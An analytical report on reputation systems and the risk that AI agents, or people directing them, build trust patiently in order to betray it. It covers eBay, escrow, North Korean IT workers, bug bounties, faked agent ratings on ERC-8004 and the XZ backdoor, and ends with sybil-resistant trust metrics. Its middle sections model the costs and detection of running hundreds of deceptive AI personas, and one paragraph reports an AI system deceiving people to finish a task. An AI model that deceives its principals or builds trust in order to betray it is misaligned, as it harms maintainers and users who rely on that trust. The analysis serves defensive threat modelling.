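Cabral and Hortaçsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, measured the value of ratings by following eBay sellers' feedback histories over time. They could not see every past sale, so they used the number of ratings a seller received each week as a stand-in for sales. Following the same seller before and after a bad rating avoids some of the problems of comparing well-rated sellers with badly rated ones, who may differ in other ways.

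A seller's weekly sales grew by 5 per cent on average before the first negative rating and shrank by 8 per cent afterwards. At those rates, someone with 100 sales a week would have about 122 after four weeks of growth, but only 72 after four weeks of decline. Later negative ratings did much less damage, and they arrived 25 per cent faster than the first. Sellers may have taken less care once they had a negative rating, or buyers may have complained more readily once someone else had.

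Cabral and Hortaçsu found that the lower an eBay seller's reputation was, the more likely the seller was to leave, and that sellers received more negative feedback just before leaving than their lifetime average. Some may have decided to leave and then stopped sending what they sold, while others may have run into trouble, shipped late and given up. The result fits both explanations, so it is evidence that conduct worsens near the end of a seller's career, but not that sellers plan this.

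An earlier version of the study, Cabral and Hortaçsu (2004), pointed out that people could build favourable feedback by buying before they sold. A buyer can earn praise by paying promptly, without having held anyone else's money. The practice isn't in itself a sign of fraud, since their model suggested that better sellers had more to gain from it.

Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, estimated from eBay data and a survey that just 25 transactions are enough to identify a seller's type correctly more than 95 per cent of the time, even though ratings are biased. But a record of past conduct would not reveal a seller who was waiting to cheat.

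### When the trusted party is the platform

Escrow is a common protection against sellers who take the money and send nothing. A third party holds the buyer's payment and releases it once the goods arrive. Darknet markets, hidden websites that mainly sell illegal drugs, relied on escrow because their customers couldn't go to the police or reverse a Bitcoin payment. Sellers had ratings much like those on eBay, but each market's anonymous operators held the money.

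Evolution, one of the largest of these markets, opened in January 2014. In March 2015 its operators stopped withdrawals, blamed technical problems, and then disappeared with their users' deposits, a fraud known as an exit scam. Estimates at the time put the loss at about $12 million in Bitcoin.

The case fits fairly well with the three conditions for building trust in order to betray it. The operators provided a service that users wanted, users came to trust them with money, and the theft depended on that trust. Nobody has shown whether the operators planned the theft from the start. The users' elaborate ratings gave no warning because they covered the sellers, not the operators who held the deposits.

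One remedy is a payment that needs signatures from two of three parties: the buyer, the seller and the market. The market can then settle a dispute by siding with the buyer or the seller, but it can't take the money alone.

### North Korean workers in ordinary jobs

The closest human equivalent to a large group of patient agents working in parallel is North Korea's programme of remote IT workers. The government places skilled programmers in remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities, and uses their pay to fund itself and its weapons programmes. The FBI and agencies of other governments warned in July 2026 that these programmers find work through online platforms or directly from companies, and build websites, mobile apps and blockchain software. Helpers in the United States and elsewhere receive the companies' laptops at "laptop farms", so that the programmers appear to be in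 those countries.

*Justice Department Announces Coordinated Actions to Combat North Korean Remote IT Worker* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026) reports charges against 14 people in October and operations at more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas. Prosecutors say two Americans helped one group earn over $3 million from about 70 companies in 17 states (Greig, 2026, *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million*). That averages roughly $43,000 per company, which looks more like months of wages than large thefts.

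The whole programme is far bigger. The law firm Baker McKenzie cites a US Treasury figure of nearly $800 million for 2024. At an average of $100,000 a year per job, that would mean about 8,000 jobs, although the true average may be quite different.

Most of this money seems to come from doing the work. WaterISAC, which shares security warnings among water utilities, says some workers complete their tasks for the pay but also use their access to collect sensitive data, which they can later use to extort the employer. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Conducting Data Extortion* (2025) warns that workers have held stolen code and data for ransom after being discovered, and in some cases have published the code.

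That timing fits the payoff model described earlier, because a worker who has been found out has no future wages to lose. An employer who uncovers such a worker should therefore cut off access before saying anything.

Other workers allegedly stole from their employers before being discovered. HR Dive reports that in June 2025 US authorities charged four North Koreans over the theft of cryptocurrency then worth more than $900,000 from two companies. Prosecutors allege that a blockchain research firm in Atlanta hired one of the men in December 2020 and a Serbian company hired another in May 2021. Both men gained their employers' trust and received projects that gave them access to the companies' cryptocurrency. The man at the Serbian company allegedly stole about $175,000 in February 2022, and the man at the Atlanta firm about $740,000 a month later. The Serbian company had also hired another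 member of the group after the man it hired in 2021 recommended him.

If the allegations are true, these two thefts came after about nine and fifteen months of apparently acceptable work, and depended on access the men had earned through that work. The first condition needs the same qualification here as for Kai Gritun, because sanctions forbid paying North Korea even for good code.

Running many workers at once spreads the risk, since losing one job costs the government only one salary. But it also creates links that an employer can look for, and these can expose a group even when every member does good work. The FBI notes that workers have reused phone numbers and email addresses on résumés supposedly from different applicants.

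AI has made hiring fraud easier. By January 2025, the FBI had seen workers use AI and face-swapping software in video interviews. *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Nisos infiltrated a group that relied on AI in its interviews. People still ran these schemes, and the published evidence is about AI helping people in interviews, not agents holding jobs on their own.

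### What a high rank buys in a bug bounty

In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders for reporting security flaws in its products. HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for many companies, gives each hacker a public reputation score that rises or falls depending on whether their reports are valid. Severe flaws and large rewards carry more weight. A separate score, called Signal, reflects the quality of the hacker's past reports.

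According to HackerOne's *Invitations*, hackers with high enough scores and a clean conduct record join the pool that receives access to private programmes, which they must not discuss. HackerOne's *Fair and Transparent Hacker Invitations* explains that higher-scoring hackers get most of the early invitations. HackerOne gives Signal as much weight as reputation so that newcomers with good reports can compete with long-standing members. This is fairer to newcomers, but it also lets anyone who intends to misuse access build the required trust faster.

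A good record can also bring more money. Under rules GitHub (2026) introduced in July, its best researchers join an invitation-only tier with faster responses and higher rewards.

| Severity of the flaw | Public reward | Invitation-only reward |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

A researcher qualifies with one critical, two high, four medium or seven low-severity findings. Seven low-severity findings would earn only $1,750 at public rates, but the researcher would then earn at least three times those rates for every later finding.

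In 2025 XBOW, made by a company of the same name, became the first AI system to top HackerOne's US ranking. It tests websites for security flaws without seeing their code. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* reports nearly 1,060 submissions to public and private programmes. At the time, companies had fixed 130 of the flaws and accepted another 303 reports, and 158 reports were new or awaiting review. Another 208 were duplicates of earlier reports, 209 were "informative", meaning they called for no fix, and 36 were marked not applicable.

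Companies had therefore accepted about 41 per cent of the submissions, or 60 per cent counting duplicates, which are usually real flaws that someone else reported first. This is an impressive record, but it doesn't match XBOW's statement in the same post that programme owners confirmed every submission. XBOW's staff also reviewed each report before sending it, as HackerOne's rules on automated tools required, and helped work out which targets were allowed. One programme banned automatic scanners and removed XBOW for that reason.

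Waisman (2025), in *XBOW on HackerOne*, writes that XBOW ranked first worldwide for the second quarter of 2025. The company then stopped pursuing the rankings and concentrated on selling the system to customers. It had earned its reputation partly to show what its product could do, and it used the reputation for that purpose.

A dishonest agent with the same rank could do more harm than a newcomer, because it would have access to private programmes. If it found a serious flaw there, it could sell the flaw instead of reporting it, and the company might never know that anyone had found it. But whatever the agent's rank, the company can still test each alleged flaw before paying. This is the main check on the agent's reports, and it is much easier than judging whether a contributor is honest.

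### How AI reports overwhelmed curl

The main problem for many programmes has been the number of reports. The curl project, which makes a free tool for transferring data over the internet, used to pay for reports of security flaws. Its leader, Daniel Stenberg, estimated that fewer than 5 per cent of the reports in 2025 were legitimate, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation told Axios that checking one report could take a maintainer two to eight hours.

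Stenberg tried several defences before curl ended its bounty at the end of January 2026. LWN reports that he asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. He also tried public shaming, which helped a little.

Curl returned to HackerOne in March without paying rewards. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that weak AI reports were no longer a problem. Almost every report now involved AI, but 15 to 16 per cent described confirmed vulnerabilities, whereas fewer than 5 per cent of reports in 2025 were legitimate. The volume of reports had also roughly doubled since 2025. By late May, according to Willison (2026) in *The pressure*, Stenberg was receiving more than one report a day and working longer hours than ever.

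Dropping the rewards may have discouraged careless reporters. But maintainers of Firefox, Python, the Linux kernel and many other projects told Stenberg in an informal poll that they had seen the same trend, which a change in curl's rules can't explain. Better AI models are probably the larger cause.

Some projects responded to the earlier flood of reports by relying more on reporters' records. Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) explains that this widely used JavaScript project received over 30 reports in a month, more than its team could handle, and began requiring reporters to have a Signal score of at least 1.0. At first newcomers could still send a limited number of reports, but from 19 February those without a score had to contact the project's security team through a chat service instead of HackerOne. GitHub's newer rule is less strict and lets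 people below its threshold make up to four initial submissions.

These rules save maintainers time, but they also make an existing record more valuable. An agent that has already sent a few sound reports can get past rules that block an honest beginner, and an account with a good score becomes more attractive to steal or buy.

### Ratings for AI agents on a blockchain

On HackerOne, companies at least test reports before anyone gains reputation. ERC-8004, a standard launched on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026, is meant to give AI agents reputations without a central company. Each agent gets a public identity, and others can publish ratings of the agent. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined all 173,473 agents registered on three blockchains by 13 May. Most were placeholders. Only 3 per cent on Ethereum, 4 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 per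 cent on Base had a valid registration file that listed at least one service.

The registry stops an agent's owner or authorised operator from rating it, but the owner can use another account. Raters don't have to show that they dealt with the agent, and at least 98.7 per cent of the ratings on each chain didn't refer to any payment or task.

Ratings are also extremely cheap to fake. Suppose an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, and the highest possible rating is 100. The number of perfect ratings needed to raise its average to a target *t* is

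*k* = *n*(*t* − *m*) ÷ (100 − *t*), rounded up.

An agent with four ratings averaging 80 would need four more ratings of 100 to raise its average to 90. The median agent needed only one, because most agents had few ratings. A fake rating typically cost 5.5 cents on Ethereum and about a quarter of a cent on Base. Among agents on Base with traceable payments, the median had received 70 cents, about 259 times the cost of a fake rating there.

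The registry doesn't restrict ratings to between 0 and 100. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero.

Xiong and colleagues looked for groups of raters that one person probably controlled. A new blockchain account usually needs a little currency for transaction fees before it can do anything, so they traced which account first sent money to each rater, and which account first funded that one. If several raters led back to the same source, the researchers flagged all of those raters. They excluded sources that were programs running on the blockchain, since these may serve many unrelated people. They then removed every rating from the flagged accounts.

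| Blockchain | Agents with ratings | Raters | Raters flagged | Ratings flagged | Rated agents left with no valid rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 1,559 | 618 | 73.5% | 41.4% | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 4,310 | 76 | 59.2% | 96.3% | 77.9% |
| Base | 28,592 | 3,073 | 90.6% | 92.6% | 86.8% |

A shared source of money doesn't prove that one person controls the accounts. Unrelated people might get their first currency from the same exchange or sponsor, so the filter may have removed some honest ratings. It could also miss a group whose accounts had no visible source in common.

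In the largest cases, however, the raters' behaviour supports the suspicion. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 raters with a common source wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of all ratings there. On Base, the researchers traced 80 accounts to one operator. Each account had given ten agents a perfect score, and 79 of the accounts never did anything afterwards.

The fake ratings could lower scores as well as raise them. Among agents that still had ratings after the flagged ones were removed, the median score fell by 11 points on Ethereum but rose by 9.1 points on BNB Smart Chain.

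An attacker would not need to spend time building a real record on a registry like this, because a fake one can be bought for less than the price of a stamp. An agent's identity is also a token that its owner can transfer, and the ratings belong to the identity, so a new owner would inherit them.

### Escrow, delayed payment and verified identity

Some AI agents already use escrow. On the Base blockchain, a client can pay into a shared contract before an agent starts a job. An evaluator may check the result, and the contract then pays the agent, or refunds the client if the job fails or expires. This protects the client from an agent that takes the money and does nothing, even if the client knows nothing about the agent's past.

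Escrow doesn't make the resulting ratings honest. Xiong and colleagues traced the payments behind 669 ratings on Base, and 668 of those payments had gone to this escrow. Yet flagged raters wrote 92.6 per cent of all ratings on Base that claimed proof of payment, the same share as among ratings with no evidence. Someone who controls both the client and the agent can pay themselves and lose only the fees. Xiong and colleagues recommend requiring each rating to refer to an interaction that others can verify. That would still help, because a fake rating would then cost a share of a payment in fees rather than a fraction of a cent.

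Escrow also doesn't cover harm outside the job. A North Korean programmer who delivered working code would pass the client's inspection and collect the money, even if they had also copied data from the company's systems. Holding back a month's pay of, say, $10,000 would hardly have deterred the alleged theft of $740,000.

Delayed payment works better when the seller can steal only what customers pay. Suppose a seller takes $10,000 in orders each week and the first complaints about missing goods arrive after two weeks. A marketplace that pays at once would have handed over $20,000 by then, but one that waits three weeks would still hold all of it and could refund the buyers. Marketplaces usually pay trusted sellers sooner, which removes this protection just as their sales, and the amount they could steal, are growing. A marketplace could instead keep the delay and reward a good record with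 lower fees.

Verified identity should deter people who would otherwise cheat and return under a new name. HackerOne uses it in addition to reputation, and opens some of its more exclusive programmes only to people who have passed a background or identity check. But the North Korean scheme uses the identities of real people, some stolen and some bought. Most people may be reluctant to lend their identities, as Friedman and Resnick expected, but such a scheme needs only the few who will do it for money.

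The FBI advises employers to repeat identity checks throughout a remote worker's employment and to do as much of the hiring as possible in person. Both measures make it harder for one person to get a job and another to do it. They would be expensive for a platform whose jobs pay $50 each, and they would not expose a freelancer who passes the identity checks but hands the work to an AI agent.

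## The argument that AI agents make patient deception cheap

A freelancer who hands work to an AI agent saves labour, and someone who wanted to earn a maintainer's trust in order to betray it could do the same. Techdirt's *Why Powerful But Hard To Detect Backdoors Could Become A Routine Problem* quotes an article from FastCode that makes this case about XZ Utils. It warns that a reputation the attackers took three years to build might now take "months or even weeks", and that many such campaigns could run at once. Set out step by step, the argument has five premises:

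1. Labour was the main cost of the build phase.
2. AI agents cut that cost sharply.
3. One controller can run many personas at once, each presented as a separate contributor.
4. Institutions cannot tell these personas' records from honest ones.
5. Some controller, human or AI, wants to betray the institutions.

The conclusion is that a kind of attack only a few humans are known to have carried out will become common. The actual number is uncertain. In Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor*, the security expert Bruce Schneier doubts that XZ was the only attempt of its kind and thinks others have succeeded. This is his judgement, since nobody can count backdoors that stay hidden.

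### What made the build phase expensive

Nobody outside the operation knows what the XZ attack cost. A reader commenting on LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* (2024) guessed that it took one star programmer and a few colleagues working part-time for several years, which a medium-sized criminal hacking company could afford. As a simpler estimate, if one programmer who costs $150,000 a year spent half their time on Jia Tan's honest work for 28 months, that work would have cost $175,000.

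However, labour did not set the pace. Jia Tan wrote more than 500 patches in that period, about four a week. An agent could write that many much faster, but Lasse Collin could not have reviewed them any faster, so FastCode's "weeks" look unrealistic for a project like XZ. The event-stream attacker did need only weeks, without AI, because the package's author was eager to hand it over. An agent wouldn't shorten the wait, but it would make it cheaper, because an idle agent costs almost nothing to run.

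The need to build personal ties is a smaller obstacle for AI agents than it seems. Collin valued the help Jia Tan gave him off the public mailing list, but an agent can also write friendly emails and discuss code in private. It can't meet a maintainer in person, but many open-source developers never do that either.

A long wait also gives the target time to change. On 29 February 2024, five days after the first backdoored release of XZ, a developer proposed a change to systemd, the program that manages background services on most Linux systems. The change would have stopped systemd's library from loading XZ's library, closing the backdoor's route into the login program. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, people had mentioned the idea twice in late January, and systemd's developers accepted the change on 5 March. It could have made more than two years of the attacker's work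 worthless within months, and the security researcher Kevin Beaumont speculated that the attacker had hurried because of it.

An attacker with personas in many projects could lose a few targets this way and still have others. Spreading the risk would be harder for an attacker who wanted one particular target, as the event-stream attacker wanted Copay's users.

### What an agent's patches cost

Labour was probably still the largest expense, and agents have made it much cheaper. *SWE Atlas* (2026) tested models on answering questions about code and writing tests. The models that did best for their price cost about $0.35 to $1.90 per task, and some others cost more. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) found that each attempt by an agent to resolve an issue in a software project cost $1.59 on average. Agents succeeded in 31.5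 per cent of attempts, so each success cost about $5.

The strongest models cost more. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged $26.54 and 45 minutes per task on a set of difficult tests, not all of them about programming. But the price of a given level of ability tends to fall quickly. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) finds that the cheapest run to solve at least 60 per cent of the tasks on the Aider coding benchmark cost $186.50 in December 2024 and $4.80 by August 2025.

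An agent can pass a test without satisfying a maintainer, and Artificial Analysis (2026), the company behind the tests that Fable 5.2 took, has now added a benchmark that grades agents on whether a maintainer would merge their changes. In September 2025, chris_se (2025) wrote in *"AI" alarmism* that language models were very far from being able to carry out an attack like the one on XZ. That view is now out of date on ordinary patches, since Kai Gritun had 23 commits accepted within about two weeks.

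Agents also need supervision. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) simulated teams of people and agents, and in most scenarios the people cost more than the agents. An attacker would face a similar cost, because an unsupervised agent may behave like the one that disrupted Fedora. Checking 500 patches for ten minutes each would take a person 83 hours, worth about $6,300 at $75 an hour.

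| Who writes the 500 patches | Writing | Supervision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer, half-time for 28 months | $175,000 | none | $175,000 |
| Agent at $5 per success | $2,500 | $6,300 | $8,800 |
| Agent at $26.54 per task | $13,300 | $6,300 | $19,500 |

On these assumptions, agents cut the cost of the build phase by a factor of 9 to 20. Many of Jia Tan's changes were to documentation and translations, which may be easier than the benchmark tasks. The table leaves out the cost of preparing the betrayal, which took unusual skill in the XZ case.

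### Whether cheap patches still earn trust

If everyone can produce good patches with little effort, good patches are weaker evidence of skill. In the earlier example, the unskilled programmer's patches were sound three times in ten. With an agent that gets them right nine times in ten, that programmer would look exactly like the skilled one.

Neil (2026), in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, calls accepted contributions a kind of currency and complains that people can now use AI to appear to care about a project they have never used. Findy Network's *Autonomous LLMs Compromise Open Source Trust* argues that peer review used to work partly because a poor patch damaged its sender's reputation, but someone with a disposable identity can now discard it after a rejection.

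Newcomers to open source already have a harder time getting their work accepted. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) used data on 294 popular projects from 2023 and 2024 to forecast 2025 without the surge in AI-assisted work. The share of pull requests merged was 18 per cent below the forecast for people who contributed to a project only once, but only 3 per cent below it for repeat contributors. The study had no comparison group of projects untouched by AI, and the fall may reflect worse patches as much as stricter maintainers. Still, the difference suggests that a patient persona would meet most of the resistance at the start.

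The new tests that maintainers favour may not stop an agent either. Afroz and colleagues surveyed 229 open-source practitioners, and 67 per cent said they were likely to make contributors show that they understood their own changes, but a capable agent can explain a patch. Only 39 per cent said they were likely to require a verified identity or an endorsement from a trusted member.

Employers on the job site Freelancer.com faced a similar problem earlier, when AI made it easy to write a good application. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) measured how closely each application for a coding job was tailored to the advertisement. Before language models were common, an application that was one standard deviation better tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less. Tailoring also predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After language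 models became common, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted whether workers would complete the job.

The extent of the harm is less clear. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation of a market where applications reveal nothing, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), which also used data from Freelancer, found no evidence that overall hiring rates or wages had changed. Employers on Freelancer could still use other evidence about workers.

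Unlike a job application, a patch is useful even if it proves nothing about the sender. Maintainers could therefore keep merging good patches but stop treating them as grounds for promotion. A controller would then have supplied hundreds of free improvements without gaining any authority. That would be excellent for the project, but institutions seem slow to adapt. *The Software Supply Chain as a Market for Lemons* (Williams, 2026) reviewed 252 web sources and 870 Reddit threads about how people judge open-source software. More than half of the web sources gave advice without describing anything anyone had done.

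### Running 200 personas at once

Low costs matter more if one controller can make many attempts. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) expect that a single adversary could run thousands of AI personas for political influence. Getting 200 personas promoted would be harder than having them post opinions, because each needs a project that wants its help.

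Suppose each persona has a 1 per cent chance of gaining release rights somewhere. (This number is only an illustration, as nobody has measured the real one.) If the personas succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.01)ⁿ

With 200 personas, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent, and the controller could expect two successes on average. At $8,800 per persona, the operation would cost about $1.8 million, or $0.9 million per success, compared with $17.5 million per success if people did the work. Checking the patches would take more than 16,000 hours, so the controller would need three or four full-time supervisors for the 28 months. A government or a large criminal group could fund and staff this, but most individuals could not.

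The 87 per cent figure depends heavily on the personas being independent of one another. Suppose each persona also has a 2 per cent chance that someone discovers it before any of the group gains release rights. If a discovery removes only that persona, the controller's chance of success barely changes. If it exposes the whole group, the controller can succeed only if nobody discovers any of the 200, which has a probability of 0.98²⁰⁰, or 1.8 per cent. Multiplying this by 87 per cent gives the controller about a 1.5 per cent chance of success.

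| Personas | No discoveries | A discovery removes one persona | A discovery removes them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 40 | 33% | 33% | 15% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% | 8% |
| 200 | 87% | 86% | 1.5% |

With these numbers, a controller whose personas are all linked does best with about 40, and a group of 200 does little better than a single persona. In practice the effect would be smaller if some personas gained release rights early and used them before anyone discovered the others.

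The attempts may also not be independent even if none is discovered. The 1 per cent chance of success might reflect doubt about whether maintainers anywhere would promote an agent like this, rather than luck with each maintainer. In the extreme case, where the method works on every project or on none, making 200 attempts still gives only a 1 per cent chance of any success. A company that supplies the AI model could also end all the attempts at once by closing an account.

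### Finding the links between personas

Each persona's record might look as ordinary on its own as Jia Tan's did. Przymus and Durieux warned that people could use language models to generate believable contributions and build false credibility, and proposed crediting automated changes to the tool instead of the person. This would stop people from gaining a reputation for a machine's work, but only if they disclosed using it.

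Signs of AI use would not expose a persona as fake, because many honest people use the same tools. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a dataset of nearly a million pull requests that agents made in 2025, and an estimate that 22 to 29 per cent of the projects in another study had adopted coding agents by February 2026.

A group of accounts leaves more evidence than a single account. According to Schroeder and colleagues, investigators usually find coordinated accounts by looking for behaviour too similar to be independent. But they expect AI personas to vary their language and timing enough to evade older detectors. Similar style is also weak evidence that accounts have the same controller, because so many unrelated people use the same few models.

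The timing of Jia Tan's activity was more informative. In a discussion archived by Openwall (2024), one participant noted that setting a false time zone is much easier than faking working hours. An agent's hours need not match its operator's, so they reveal less about where the operator lives. However, several accounts that stop and restart together may depend on the same computer or person.

Shared infrastructure is probably the best lead. Two hundred personas need accounts, computers and access to a model, and someone has to pay for them. A common source of money led researchers to the 80 accounts that had rated AI agents on the Base blockchain, and shared contact details have exposed North Korean IT workers. A volunteer maintainer sees almost none of this, though GitHub or an AI company may see some of it. So the claim that institutions can't tell the records apart is fairly strong for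 a maintainer looking at one account, but weaker for a platform looking at thousands.

Institutions may make the problem worse if they let AI decide whom to trust. In Afroz and colleagues' survey, 48 per cent of respondents said they were likely to use AI tools as a first filter for contributions. *The Long Con on the Web* (2026) tested whether coding agents become easier to defraud after a website has given them correct help. An agent running GPT-5.5 was defrauded in 25.0 per cent of 56 scenarios when the website had not helped it before, and in 85.7 per cent when the website had helped it five times. A second agent's rate rose from 37.5 to 67.9 per cent.

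These agents were using websites, not reviewing contributors, so the figures don't apply directly to open source. But they suggest that a build phase could be extremely short where an AI system grants the trust.

### Who would want the betrayal

The controller might be a human who directs agents, an agent that betrays trust to complete an assigned task, or an agent with lasting aims of its own. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) draws a related distinction between personas that people mostly direct and groups of agents that adapt and organise themselves. Scott Shambaugh argues on The Shamblog that it makes little difference whether a few people drive large numbers of agents or badly supervised agents rewrite their own goals. That may be true for the victim, but the difference greatly affects how likely the attack is.

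There is good evidence that some people want to betray trust they have earned. The XZ and event-stream attackers did, and so did the North Korean workers if prosecutors are right about them. No public case shows a human using agents for the whole period of building trust, but someone already willing to spend two years on it has an obvious reason to try agents, which are cheaper. An AI model's refusal to do harm would offer little protection during this period, because the controller would ask only for honest work.

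An agent might also deceive people to help it finish a task. AISI's test of Mythos 5 is evidence of such deception, but not of patient deception. Most tasks given to agents last hours or days, and two years of good work would rarely be the best way to complete one. The risk would be greater for an agent with an ongoing goal, such as getting a company's software adopted as widely as possible.

An agent with lasting aims of its own would have to keep them even when its operator changed the model. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 within months of Mythos 5, so an agent carrying out a 28-month plan might have its model replaced several times. No public case or experiment shows an agent keeping a hidden aim through a comparable series of replacements. For now, the evidence that someone would want the betrayal comes from what humans have done.

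### Why attackers may still prefer quick attacks

Even if all five premises are true, patient deception could remain rare, because AI makes other attacks cheaper too. Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson (2026), in *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI*, write that language models can find vulnerabilities faster and on a larger scale than any human team. A controller with $1.8 million could spend it searching for existing flaws instead of running 200 helpful personas for more than two years.

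Quick attacks can also reach many people. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reports a weakness in npm's publishing system that exposed more than 1,500 packages with a combined 10 million downloads. An attacker could have exploited it without first fixing bugs to earn trust. *The first AI agent worm is months away, if that* (Lemmer-Webber, 2026) describes an actual attack on a package called cline, which secretly installed OpenClaw on about 4,000 users' machines before anyone detected it.

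Even attackers who want a good reputation may find it easier to fake one, since faking a download count takes less work than maintaining a library. *Reputation Radar #12* (2026) reports that the security company JFrog spent six months tracking an operation that faked hundreds of millions of npm downloads. In *Manufactured credibility meets AI-assisted discovery (Island)*, Neely (2026) describes 88 GitHub repositories with faked popularity and development histories. When researchers at the security company Island asked ChatGPT to recommend software of a certain kind, one of these repositories was among its top suggestions. Both companies sell protection against such attacks, so they have an interest in making the threat seem serious.

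Another advantage of quick attacks is that they can be repeated. Someone could attempt one every week during the 28 months that one patient persona needs. If each attempt had the same 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 121 attempts would be about 70 per cent. The attacker could learn from each failure, and being caught once would not waste two years of preparation.

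Patiently earning trust usually gives an attacker longer-lasting access than stealing an account, because the owner of a stolen account can notice and take it back. Jia Tan, by contrast, could publish official releases, answer questions about them and explain away a warning sign. This matters most to an attacker who wants to stay hidden for a long time, such as an intelligence service, and much less to a thief who needs only a few hours.

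Cheap agents will probably lead many more contributors to build trust through merged patches, since people also have harmless reasons to collect them. It is much less certain that betrayals of important projects will become common. That becomes more likely if better security makes accounts harder to steal while projects still promote contributors mainly for their patches.

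## Which reputation systems hold against many patient agents

A project that stops promoting people mainly for their patches needs another way to decide whom to trust. Computer scientists have worked on this problem for more than two decades, but they have mostly focused on fake trust, such as praise exchanged among a thousand accounts that one person created. A patient agent earns praise from real people by doing real work, so a system that is very good at resisting fake trust can still do almost nothing against such an agent.

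### Why a score based only on links can be faked

*Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proved that no symmetric reputation function is sybilproof. A reputation function takes a map of who trusts whom and gives each participant a score. As the computer scientist Traupman explains, it is symmetric if relabelling the participants leaves the scores unchanged, so only the pattern of links matters. It is sybilproof if nobody can do better by creating extra identities.

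To see why the two can't go together, suppose a site has 1,000 members and Alice has the highest score. An attacker creates 1,000 accounts and makes them trust each other in the same pattern as the real members. One of the new accounts then has links that match Alice's, so a symmetric function must give it the same score.

Measuring trust from a particular starting point avoids this problem because it makes the function nonsymmetric. Cheng and Friedman described a general family of such measures, based on paths and flows through the map, and gave conditions under which they are sybilproof. In a flow-based measure, each link limits how much trust can pass through it. If Alice trusts Ben up to 5 units and Ben trusts Carl up to 3, then Carl's score from Alice's point of view is 3. Carl could create a thousand accounts that trust him without limit, but his score would still be 3, because Alice's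 trust can reach him only through Ben. The copied community in the earlier example would score zero, because no real member trusts anyone in it.

But if Carl declares that he trusts his thousand accounts, each can also score 3 when Alice checks them one at a time. If 3 is enough to join, they all get in.

### Advogato: limiting the damage from a mistaken vouch

Raph Levien built Advogato to close that gap. The website opened in November 1999 as a message board for free-software developers, who certified each other as Apprentice, Journeyer or Master. Members needed certification to post articles. *Attack Resistant Trust Metrics* (Levien, 2004) explains that the site calculated everyone's status at once, so trust used to admit one account was not available to admit another.

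The calculation started from a "seed" of members whom the site trusted from the outset. Every other member's capacity depended on their distance from the seed. *A comparison of two trust metrics* (Ruderman, 2004) lists capacities of 800 for the seed, 200 for members one or two steps away, and 50 for those three steps away. An accepted member used one unit and could pass the rest to people they had certified.

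Suppose some honest members mistakenly certify accounts that belong to an attacker. If *c* is the capacity of each of these members, then

number of bad accounts accepted ≤ sum of (*c* − 1) over the mistaken members

If one member with a capacity of 50 makes this mistake, the attacker can get at most 49 accounts accepted, no matter how many it creates. If a member with a capacity of 200 makes it too, the limit rises to 248.

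Levien reported that Advogato had very little spam or trolling in about its first 18 months, when it had over 1,000 active members. That is encouraging, but a small site for programmers may not have attracted many determined attackers.

Ruderman also found a flaw in the guarantee. The formula uses members' capacities after the attack, and an attacker may be able to increase them by moving members closer to the seed. In Ruderman's example, an attacker fools one member with a capacity of 400 and 400 members with a capacity of 1, which should allow at most 399 bad accounts. One of the attacker's accepted accounts then certifies the 400 minor members, whose capacity rises to 25, and the limit becomes 9,999. (The number actually accepted could be much lower, since enough trust would still have to reach those members from the seed.)

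When Ruderman's *The Advogato trust metric is not attack-resistant* appeared online, a reader objected that an attacker might be able to influence only whether people certify the attacker's own accounts. Ruderman replied that the attack would still work, with no more than four times the effort. Google's PageRank, which ranks web pages by their links, avoids the problem if its starting pages are trustworthy, because its limit on an attack depends on scores from before the attack.

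Advogato's members also made plain mistakes. Someone opened an account called "rms" and claimed to be Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement. By December 2004, 288 members had certified the impostor as a Master. One of them was fairly sure the account was fake but certified it anyway, reasoning that Stallman deserved the praise.

### When the vouches are real

The formula relies on members rarely vouching for bad accounts. Suppose instead that 200 agents do good work until members certify them, with a different member, who has a capacity of 50, certifying each one. The limit on bad accounts is then 200 × 49, or 9,800, which is high enough to let in all 200. The members haven't been careless, because the work they saw was good.

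Levien acknowledged that the method can only limit the number of hostile members, not keep out individual ones. One troll among 1,000 members of a message board is a nuisance, but one hostile maintainer was enough to plant a backdoor in XZ Utils. Lasse Collin was the obvious starting point for any calculation of trust in that project, and he trusted Jia Tan.

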